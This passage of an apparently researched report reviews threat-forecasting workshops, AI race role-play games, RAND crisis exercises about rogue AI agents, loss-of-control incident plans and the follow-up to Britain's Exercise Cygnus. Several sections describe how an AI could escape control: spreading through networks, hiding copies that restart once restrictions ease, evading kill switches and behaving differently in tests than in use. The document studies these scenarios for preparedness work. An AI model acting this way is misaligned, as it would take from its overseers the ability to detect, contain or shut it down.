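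The story has enough detail to design a better countermeasure. Gill's company could keep the AI on its own computers in the United States and send only instructions for the grid to the university. The state could still misuse the instructions, but it could not copy the AI into an army. The company would pay for secure connections and might lose the tax relief. Once a year it could hire outsiders to try to copy the AI from the university's side, and Gill would sign the published result. The Oxford group considered this kind of central access but left out these details. It could have proposed the full plan if the workbook had included a question about costs and tests.

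The group may also have been short of time. The workbook allots 5 minutes to the dice and 15 minutes to each of the three parts about the person and the threat, but lists no time for the backcasting. The group's last milestone is a force with no networked equipment that a hostile AI could take over. It is called "Equipped With Only Kinetic System troops", and the initials spell EWOKS, the creatures in *Star Wars* who defeat a better-armed enemy with logs and stones.

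### What the final report left out

The published recommendations are vaguer than the workbook. The group had written that an international organisation must oversee AI by 2022 to keep it from becoming a weapon. The final report drops the date and recommends that governments "explore the creation of" such an organisation. Kill switches became something for industry to consider. The restriction on research abroad, the proposal that was clearest about who should act, does not appear among the actions for government.

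Johnson and colleagues sort about two dozen actions by who should take them: academia, industry, non-profit organisations, individuals or government. None has a deadline, and one tells individuals to "trust your gut". The actions are probably this general because four people looked for what 22 futures had in common, which meant leaving out details that belonged to only one story.

A few specific ideas survived. One is that ports relying on AI for security should use separate AI systems to inspect goods, receive them and guard the site, with people making spot checks. This blocks an identifiable step in the attack, because an attacker who has corrupted one system still cannot get a bomb through. A port authority could test the idea by sending through a harmless dummy and seeing which checks detect it. The report does not estimate what the extra systems and inspectors would cost.

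Another comes from the story of Harriet Downs, a programmer at Goldman Sachs. A stranger shows Harriet a compromising video and demands that she insert code into the bank's trading system. The report recommends whistleblower programmes to protect people from blackmail, and Johnson and Vanatta suggest that a personnel manager who reads the story might set up a safe way for employees to report such demands. This is inexpensive, it is clear who would be responsible for it, and it removes much of the blackmailer's power, provided that Harriet believes she will keep her job. It also works whether or not the blackmailer used AI to find her.

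### Checking the flags

The Army Cyber Institute had tried the method in August 2016 with 25 participants, 13 of them its own staff. The others included Chris Claremont, who wrote the *X-Men* comics. They produced 14 futures set in 2026, which Johnson describes in *A Widening Attack Plain*. The pilot focused on what the Army could do, so it was clearer than in the later workshop who was responsible for acting. Johnson divided the gates into things the Army could do itself, things it could do with others, and things it could only influence. Even so, one gate is to persuade all countries to "play nice with each other", and many begin with verbs like "promote" and "advocate".

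The pilot's flags are more concrete than those in the story of Gill. Gill's group listed conditions, such as the economic incentive to develop AI, that could not serve as warnings because they already existed in 2017. Ten years later, readers can check several of the pilot's flags against events.

| Flag from the 2016 pilot | What happened |
|---|---|
| A hack or leak makes people question an election | Russian hackers' leaks of Democratic Party emails had begun in the month before the workshop |
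| The United States cancels its NAFTA and TPP trade agreements | It left the TPP in January 2017 and replaced NAFTA with a similar agreement in 2020 |
| A hack seriously hurts a large company's profits | The NotPetya malware cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million in 2017 |
| The United States reverses its net neutrality policy | Regulators repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025 |
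| The European Union abolishes its privacy laws | A stricter privacy law took effect in May 2018 |
| Global recession | The pandemic caused one in 2020 |

The participants were good at naming events that might happen, but it is much less clear what anyone should have concluded when those events occurred. The flags are supposed to mark points of no return, yet the net neutrality rules were removed, restored and removed again. The recession had nothing to do with cyberattacks. One worksheet lists "November 8th, 2016" as a flag, but that date was certain to arrive because it was simply the day of the coming presidential election.

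A flag is useful only if it is more likely when the threat is approaching than when it is not. Suppose planners believe there is a 10 per cent chance that some state is secretly building a robot army. If a recession is equally likely whether or not the state is building one, a recession leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. But if a state building such an army has a 50 per cent chance of ordering tanks without seats, and any other state has a 5 per cent chance, such an order raises the estimate to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53 per cent. The group thought of the tanks as an obstacle for the attacker but did not list them as a flag. They would also no longer be a useful flag, because armies now buy uncrewed vehicles openly.

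Vanatta and Johnson wrote in 2018 that practitioners could use gates and flags to judge a forecast later, by checking whether flags appeared on time and whether actions worked. They also suggested a program that would search the internet for flags. Nobody seems to have published such a check for either workshop, although a small team could do one in a few weeks.

The setting of Gill's imagined future has so far proved a good guess. In May 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and other American companies announced a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, though no host state is publicly known to have turned an American laboratory's AI into an army. The milestones were less accurate. No international organisation was overseeing military AI by the end of 2022, and the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in 2025 covers only non-military uses. The United States came closest to the proposed restriction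 on researchers in October 2022, with a rule requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, but nothing suggests that the workshop influenced it.

### Who took the next step

Johnson and Vanatta say that threatcasting works only if the participants take the next step themselves. The best evidence that they can comes from Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In 2017 an innovation laboratory there turned one of the pilot's futures into a story for a two-day meeting with Citi, GE, Intel and the logistics company DB Schenker. In the story, terrorists make smart refrigerators order huge amounts of food, which clogs the roads and ports, and then smuggle in a radioactive bomb. The companies developed five ideas and funded four of them on the spot, although Vanatta and Johnson (2020) say in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting* that all five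 received money.

Unlike the May workshop, this event included people with budgets who had come to invest. That supports the view that the guest list matters at least as much as the method. But neither account describes the five ideas, so the funding does not show that any of them would stop an attack. The laboratory's director also said that only two of the six investments from its last three events still existed.

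The Army mostly turned its results into comics. Vanatta and Johnson had found that senior leaders may not read a technical report but will read four pages of pictures. In one comic, terrorists take over the Army's automated supply system and send a deadly cargo to the docks in Seattle. The comics are meant to make soldiers think about prevention, and Vanatta and Johnson describe readers of another comic working out their own backcast. So the version that circulates most widely in the Army shows the threat but leaves the countermeasures to the reader, which the workbook was supposed to prevent.

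### Evaluations and newer versions

The fullest study of the method is a doctoral dissertation, *Thinking Like a Futurist* by Brown (2021). It compares two ways of analysing the workbooks. In a project on cyberspace and weapons of mass destruction, Brown let the themes emerge from the participants' answers. In a project on extremism, Brown began with a hypothesis and looked for evidence. The dissertation also draws on interviews with futurists trained in the method. It focuses mainly on how analysts can find something new in the stories, rather than on whether the gates make anyone safer. One of its opening questions assumes that threatcasting "works as advertised". It is also not independent, because the Army Cyber Institute sponsored the work and Johnson sat on the committee.

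Vanatta and Johnson, who promote threatcasting, acknowledged in 2020 that its qualitative results "cannot be mathematically validated" at present. A West Point cadet began simulating the refrigerator attack in 2018, with separate software agents for users, attackers and defenders. A finished simulation could compare countermeasures, but its results would depend on how the programmer expected each agent to behave.

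The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also used threatcasting and short fictional stories to identify threats for 2030, according to its *Cybersecurity Threats Fast Forward 2030*. Unusually, it later reviewed the results. *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (2024) describes a Delphi survey on the threats and a workshop on the trends and scenarios, both held in October 2023. Few of the events could have happened by then, only seven months after the original report, so the review tested the forecasts against more expert opinion. Still, an organisation that reviews its list every year or two would at least notice when a flag was no longer meaningful.

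*Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2025) argues that threatcasting stops before anyone has a security measure to test, which is much the same problem that Gill's story suggests. Vu's version begins with the beliefs that make an organisation feel safe. A financial company planning for 2040 might assume that nobody has poisoned the data behind its AI, which by then approves more than 80 per cent of transactions. The company writes down what would prove this wrong, such as an unexplained shift of more than 5 per cent in the AI's scores. That flag triggers a gate, which Vu uses to mean a formal review rather than an action, and the review leads to a specific safeguard. The company also tries to disprove the belief in advance, for example with decoy data that only an intruder would touch.

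This supplies the test that the 2017 workbook did not require, and the review makes someone responsible for deciding what to do. It suits a company that owns the system in question, but nobody owns the whole chain of events in Gill's story. A 5 per cent shift can also have innocent causes, such as a new kind of customer, so the company would have to count its false alarms before it could know whether the flag was worth watching.

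## Role-play games and crisis exercises about advanced AI

Threatcasting groups write down what defenders should do, but nobody plays an attacker trying to get around the plan. In a role-play game, a player who proposes a treaty faces rivals who may refuse to sign it, or sign it and cheat. Crisis exercises make players decide with too little time and information. Both formats show how people might respond to a proposed countermeasure, although the organisers usually decide whether the countermeasure works.

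### A game about the race to advanced AI

The best-documented game of this kind is Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) date it to 2018 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, but it grew out of an exercise that Shahar Avin tried with two researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute in July 2017, five months after he co-chaired the Oxford workshop. In the early versions, players chose their own roles and could do whatever they liked. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) count more than 30 such events, with 3 to 70 participants each, in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a Chinese city about to open on Mars, and a newly built AI that insiders were 25 to 75 per cent confident was safe. The stories varied so much that patterns were hard to see, and the designers added rules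 from 2019.

The structured game normally has four teams, playing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may take any two policy actions, from a new visa scheme to a naval blockade. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which earlier advances each new one depends on. It can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice and each team's scores for persuasion, military strength, cyber power and money. New AI products create problems such as misinformation, which lower a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them.

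At the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. More than one team often reaches it in the last turn, and each rolls separately, so a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. Under these rules, a race is dangerous even if every company is fairly careful. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe falls to 49 per cent with two systems and 34 per cent with three.

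Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups booked the other 38, usually for 8 to 12 people. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies and two insurers. The list of groups has no category for governments, but it includes three groups under "other". In at least ten games, most of the players already worked in AI development or governance.

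### How the players' countermeasures failed

Treaties were the most ambitious countermeasure. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Strict audits would be an obvious remedy, but players rarely prioritized them. A team with only two policy actions per turn must use one to set up an audit.

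Governments also tried to take control of the companies. The facilitators think this gave the best chance of a good ending, especially when combined with an international agreement. Chinese teams could nationalise a company fairly easily. American teams had to pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or the courts, and they more often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment.

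Other measures gained time at best. Companies and governments pooled their cyber defences, but with a lucky roll a rival could still steal the research in the last turn and catch up. Disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable. Some governments acted firmly on safety early in the game and then moved on to other subjects.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, although many players knew the risks well and had spent the game lecturing others about them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games often went better when players paused development earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, but they do not say how many games this happened in. If the pattern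 is real, players accept a pause much more easily while nobody is about to win, and a safeguard that depends on the leader stopping at the last moment is a poor one.

The games also produced an idea less common in workshops, a treaty that would promise every government its independence, whoever won. The team in second place often attacked the leader because it expected the winner to impose its values on everyone, and the treaty would remove much of that motive. The proposal specifies which step toward disaster to block and who must act, so it goes further on the yardstick than most of the ideas from Arizona. But a winner could break its promise. To prevent this, rivals would have to inspect each other's most secret AI systems and build the guarantees into them, and states have never allowed that kind of access. The facilitators consider the problem neglected.

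### How much the rules decide

Several of these findings depend on the game's design more than they appear to. The facilitators report that government policy was slow and reactive, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Elections disrupted American policy partly because a dice roll decided them every two turns. When a treaty collapsed, the players had chosen to cheat, but the facilitator had decided how easy cheating was.

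Players usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. Most games took place in Europe or North America or online, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so these portrayals mainly show how Western players imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators say their experience made them more accepting of China "winning" the race if an agreement protected other states, which is a large conclusion to draw from such evidence.

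Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and helped write the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also includes small companies only as occasional shocks, although start-ups built some of the leading AI models of the period.

The study also excludes every game that used a "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 and based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. Those games would have been particularly useful here because they presumably showed players published countermeasures. In the other games, players had to think of their own and often struggled.

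There is some evidence that role-play can predict what people will do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green and others on real conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted the parties' decisions badly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took on the roles and dealt with one another were much more accurate. This supports using a game to explore whether a rival would cheat on a treaty, but not whether an inspector would catch the rival, which depends on the technology.

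A smaller role-play at a 2019 strategy workshop of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, offered a similar lesson about authority. Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* reports that participants felt they had too few tools, even in seemingly powerful roles. They also found it hard to act decisively when sectors, or people within one group, did not coordinate. Channels for monitoring and communication made them feel more able to act. Inviting powerful people to a workshop may therefore not be enough if they have no budget, legal power or reliable information.

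The workshop's ten action items did not quite supply the missing tools. They include "targeted conferences" and "new AI narratives in the media", which would not stop any step in a threat scenario. An anonymous market for whistleblowing and licensed private regulators were closer to mechanisms, but the summary describes each in only one line.

### RAND's two-hour crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are much shorter than Intelligence Rising and focus on a single emergency. They use a format called "The Day After", which RAND developed to study nuclear proliferation and then applied to attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the new series, Day After AGI, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.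 The meeting takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is the most relevant to loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it that began in spring 2025. The attendance figures add up to 50 people: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in one group had government experience, compared with one of the 12 people in another.

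The first stage begins with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar reports are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

The participants quickly found that the best response depended on the attacker. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

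Some groups therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This approach was sensible, but the players did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security.

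**The second stage** is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players now wanted to fight back. They suggested measures ranging from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area, but were unsure how to do any of this effectively.

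They also disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some thought they should, perhaps by destroying machines that the agents could use. Others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need to have its message ready.

| What players wanted to do | What they found missing |
|---|---|
| Respond to the right attacker | A fast way to trace AI agents to their origin, and to tell an accident from an attack |
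| Shut down infected robots, drones and vehicles | Agreements with manufacturers, many of them abroad, and switches that still work when the software is compromised |
| Unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure | A ranking of what is most at risk, and an estimate of the harm from unplugging it |
| Coordinate with companies and allies | Communications that the agents have not entered |
| Attack the agents | A method that anyone could rely on |
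| Restore finance, food supplies and health care | Clean backup systems |
| Work with China against the agents | A private channel set up before the crisis |

Most entries in the table identify a step in the scenario and at least suggest who would have to act. For example, some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, which follows the same logic as a separate shutdown route for the scheduler in the Arizona story. But the players left the design to others. Nobody said what the switches would cost, how they would work, or how to prevent their abuse, which worried two of the groups.

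The scenario also guaranteed part of the result. Many players thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but the organisers had decided in advance that this would happen. A scenario in which defenders have almost lost by the second hour will naturally lead people to recommend better preparation. A government cannot learn from it how likely such events are, or whether money spent on backups would do more good than money spent on keeping the agents from escaping.

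### A virus and a national champion

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus designed with the help of AI. In the scenario, an accidental release has caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely made existing dangers worse or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

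Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Health authorities already do this work and know how to expand it. Better surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government can justify the expense without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Players in the Robot Insurgency had no comparable institution to build on. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system within days, and many noted that most such experts worked for private companies. A threat workshop may appear better at designing defences when its subject resembles a problem governments have faced before.

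In Europe, RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals carry out a wave of cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a model from a company that the state has publicly supported and funded. Acting against the company would mean admitting a policy failure and damaging a strategic asset. The government also has to rely on the company's own account of the risks.

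The second turn introduces an equally capable competing model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. The government's influence over the first company no longer helps much, so the turn is a simple test of the players' first answer.

Officials spent much of the time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and government experts who could evaluate a model independently. Some of their proposals included a means of enforcement. For example, a government could make public funding or contracts conditional on a developer sharing more information, and officials could check whether the information arrived.

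A numerical threshold could settle some of the arguments about what counts as an AI catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. It compares this with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's Senate Bill 53. However, the 26 deaths in Los Angeles in the Robot Insurgency would fall short of the Californian figure of more than 50, even though the AI agents were already spreading around the world. A threshold based on deaths or damage may be useful for law, but an emergency team would need one based on what the AI system is doing, such as copying itself to computers that its developer does not control.

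### From lists of needs to emergency plans

Three months before RAND published its account of the Robot Insurgency in October 2025, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) set out what an emergency plan should contain in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They came to many of the same conclusions. They concluded that there was no common way to detect a loss of control, no clear threshold for an emergency response, and little assurance that ordinary cybersecurity would contain a capable system. AI models might also behave differently during tests than in use, which would make warnings based on tests unreliable.

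Their recommendations assign tasks more clearly than the players did. AI developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly. Governments should consider making incident reporting compulsory, and should protect employees who report dangers. Governments and developers should agree on what counts as loss of control. The recommendations still leave most of the planning to developers and governments, including crucial details such as which warning sign should trigger which action. A year later, the European officials were asking for thresholds again.

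*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), by one of the three Intelligence Rising facilitators, tries to fill in more of the response. It separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No emergency plan can help with an impossible case, so the only useful work is done beforehand, for example by fitting power stations with shutdown controls that people operate by hand. With that preparation, regaining control might be extremely costly instead of impossible.

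The remaining incidents are either adversarial, meaning that an AI system deliberately works against human control, or accidental. An accident might involve many AI systems that react to one another faster than people can intervene. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials escalate step by step, with more senior approval at each level, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the danger is over. For accidents, they should install circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems.

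| Severity | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of another AI against it | Automatic kill switches and mandatory human checks |
| Class 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with international coordination | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks |
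| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The distinction is useful because a wrong decision does far more harm at the bottom of the table than at the top. Suppose an automatic switch checks a system once a day, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31 per cent. A company could tolerate that risk for a data centre that restarts within an hour, but a country could not tolerate it for its electricity supply. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2. Shutting down power and production could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

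The scheme leaves out detection and verification, which was also the largest gap for the RAND players. Officials have to know whether they face an adversary or an accident before they can choose a column, and in the first stage of the Robot Insurgency the players could not rule out a foreign government. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection is poor, but also requires extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. For most measures, the scheme specifies a level, such as a facility or a country, but not the office that would give the order.

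It is more thorough about what happens after an AI system has been cut off. A capable system might have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and computers, together with a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their restrictions. Turning the networks back on too early would restart the crisis. One proposed remedy is a second AI that hunts down the first, but it would probably have to be just as unconstrained, which makes it a doubtful safeguard.

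According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them. Brakes meant for accidents are simpler to engineer, since the systems involved have no reason to resist them.

### Companies rehearse the aftermath

AI companies run exercises of their own, although outsiders know little about them. On 9 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that leading executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). According to the article, the executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many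 people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company held "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning includes red-teaming for worst cases, but Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI. Proposals in circulation included a pause in developing advanced AI and a mandatory kill switch for it. The kill switch has supporters in both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

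There are good reasons to prepare legislation in advance. Governments pass laws quickly after a catastrophe, and a bill that specialists have had a year to criticise will probably be better than one written in a week. But a company that could lose its business in the backlash has an interest in the bill's contents. Persuading Congress also would not block any step of the cyberattack that the executives expect. Somani and colleagues had recommended that developers practise escalation, which would mean rehearsing how to recognise and stop a dangerous system. OpenAI's exercises may include this, and outsiders could judge them if the company published the results and the changes it made in response.

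### What an exercise can test

A discussion around a table can reveal that a countermeasure is missing. Whether it can test one depends on the kind of exercise and which part of the countermeasure is in doubt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the researcher Elizabeth Bartels, who divides policy games by purpose: exploring how experts understand a problem, looking for new options, changing the conditions to see how decisions change, and judging players' actions against a standard. RAND's four runs of the Robot Insurgency were mainly exploration, so a list of needs is what one would expect from them.

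Smith and colleagues at RAND intend to extend the exercise. Future runs may let players trace the attack quickly, give them better-protected infrastructure, or ask them to criticise a finished response plan. Comparing groups with and without one of these advantages would be more informative than producing another list. Suppose ten groups can identify the attacker within an hour and ten cannot. If the first ten agree on a response and the others do not, fast identification is probably worth paying for. If both sets argue just as long, the players had overestimated its value.

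Such a comparison still requires assuming that somebody can build the tool. The organisers tell the players that it works, much as a facilitator in Intelligence Rising decides how well a treaty's inspectors perform, so a success in the game proves little. A failure can be more informative if it results from a player's choice rather than the dice. If a player gets around an audit in a way its designers hadn't foreseen, a real company could do the same.

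The parts of a plan that discussion cannot test often need only a modest practical drill. To test the plan to shut down infected robots, officials could first use the written plan in a two-hour exercise and note where they get stuck. At three in the morning on a later Sunday, an official could telephone five robot manufacturers without warning and record how long it takes to reach somebody with the authority to act. Each company would then switch off ten idle machines by a route that bypasses their normal software. If two companies do not answer and a third needs the internet to send the command, the government has found problems that role-play would not have revealed, and it knows which companies to follow up with.

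## What became of the recommendations of a pandemic exercise

If an exercise reveals that some robot manufacturers do not answer the telephone, the government still has to act on that finding. AI exercises are too recent to show whether governments usually do. Pandemic planning offers an older case with unusually good records. In October 2016, a little over three years before Covid-19 arrived, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. A public inquiry later used its legal powers to obtain the documents and question the ministers and officials involved.

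### Three days of swan flu

Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 with more than 950 participants, according to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). The government did not publish the report until four years after the exercise. The participants came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the National Health Service (NHS), six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local bodies. Most worked from their usual offices and communicated by email and telephone. Ministers chaired two of the four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

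The scenario began in the seventh week of "swan flu", which could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it. Because the scenario started so late, the organisers could test the response to overloaded hospitals and mortuaries, but not attempts to stop the virus early. The government later told Parliament that the exercise was never meant to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

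The exercise report has four general findings and 22 detailed lessons. No single document explained how the whole response would work, and various laws would hinder it. Officials did not know how the public would react to mass burials or to rationed hospital care. The NHS, social care and services for the dead could not expand fast enough. Overall, the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", although health officials had issued a mock message during the exercise assuring the public that the country was well prepared.

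Some of the lessons are more fully worked out than others. One puts NHS England in charge of plans for expanding hospital capacity, with the Department of Health responsible for oversight. Another is for "all organisations" to examine staff absence. Neither has a deadline or a budget, and the report's introduction only suggests that organisations review the lessons and decide whether to do more.

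### Eight lessons out of 22

The follow-up started promptly. Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, and in March they set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board under officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. By April the board had a work plan, with all the work due in early 2018.

The inquiry's first report, former judge Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), describes how this effort faded. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources. In April 2018 two ministers wrote that a lot had been achieved and promised another update in early 2019. The ministerial committee behind the board did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had been reassuring.

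In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. The inquiry gives no count for January 2020, when the virus reached Britain, but presumably no more than eight had been finished by then. Scotland kept its own count and had eight lessons incomplete when the pandemic struck.

The government described its progress more favourably, telling Parliament in October 2020 that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* also reports that actions on all 22 had been "taken forward". This is compatible with the inquiry's figure, because a department can act on a lesson without completing it. For example, one lesson concerned the NHS's ability to expand its services, including family doctors. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that the NHS held another exercise, Pica,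 on primary care in September 2018. Pica may have been useful, but it could not by itself increase the number of doctors.

### A law and a surge plan

Two of the recommendations help to explain the difference between the eight and the 14. Cygnus participants wanted emergency legislation ready in advance, and officials had drafted a bill by January 2020. It became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week that March. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to 'breaking point' by pandemic* reported the connection at the time. The participants also wanted plans for a surge, or rapid expansion, of health and social care, but these were still incomplete when Covid-19 arrived.

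| | Emergency bill | Surge in health and social care |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Two central departments, with contributions from others | NHS England, with the Department of Health overseeing it, but also councils and private care homes |
| Money | Mainly the time of officials and lawyers | Staff, beds and equipment, as well as planning |
| Deadline | Early 2018; finished by January 2020 | Early 2018; unfinished in January 2020 |
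| Competing work | Could interrupt the drafting, but not undo it | Could interrupt the planning, and daily care used up the spare capacity |

Both tasks belonged to the same board and had the same deadline, so neither the board nor the deadline explains the result. Work on both had also already begun. The Department of Health had studied which rules to relax, and NHS England was working on a surge plan.

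The bill was easier because a small group in central government could finish it and keep it until it was needed. The surge plan depended on thousands of organisations, and some of the most important were not involved. The government had not shared the exercise's findings with private care homes, although the NHS planned to send them hospital patients. The plan also required spare capacity in a health service that, as a former chief medical officer told the inquiry, ran full every winter. A part of Cygnus held in Wales in 2014 had already identified care for adults as the most serious weakness.

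The National Audit Office found that hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes between mid-March and mid-April 2020, and the NHS did not test all of them for the virus first. A better plan could have specified in advance where patients should wait for a result, although it would not have increased the supply of tests.

Officials often blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners paused all but a few of their other activities. Northern Ireland suspended its work on surge guidance for the same reason. But the board was already a year late, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The minister Oliver Dowden argued that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could move to the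 pandemic response. The preparations also increased stocks of critical medicines, though neither benefit could replace an agreement with care homes.

### An American exercise with less time

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals practised responding to an influenza virus brought from China by travellers and expected to kill 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October found confusion about which federal agency was in charge, too little money for a response, and too little American manufacturing of protective equipment and medicines.

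The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020, about three months after the draft report on Crimson Contagion. In that time, officials could have settled who was in charge, but nobody could have built the factories. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether governments follow up on recommendations. The British government had more than three years to act after its own exercise.

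### Missing ideas, decisions and owners

A workshop's list of gaps usually mixes several kinds of problem. Some gaps exist because nobody knows enough to decide what to do. The Cygnus participants, for instance, did not know how people would react if the NHS announced that it would no longer treat everyone, and the exercise report sensibly proposed research.

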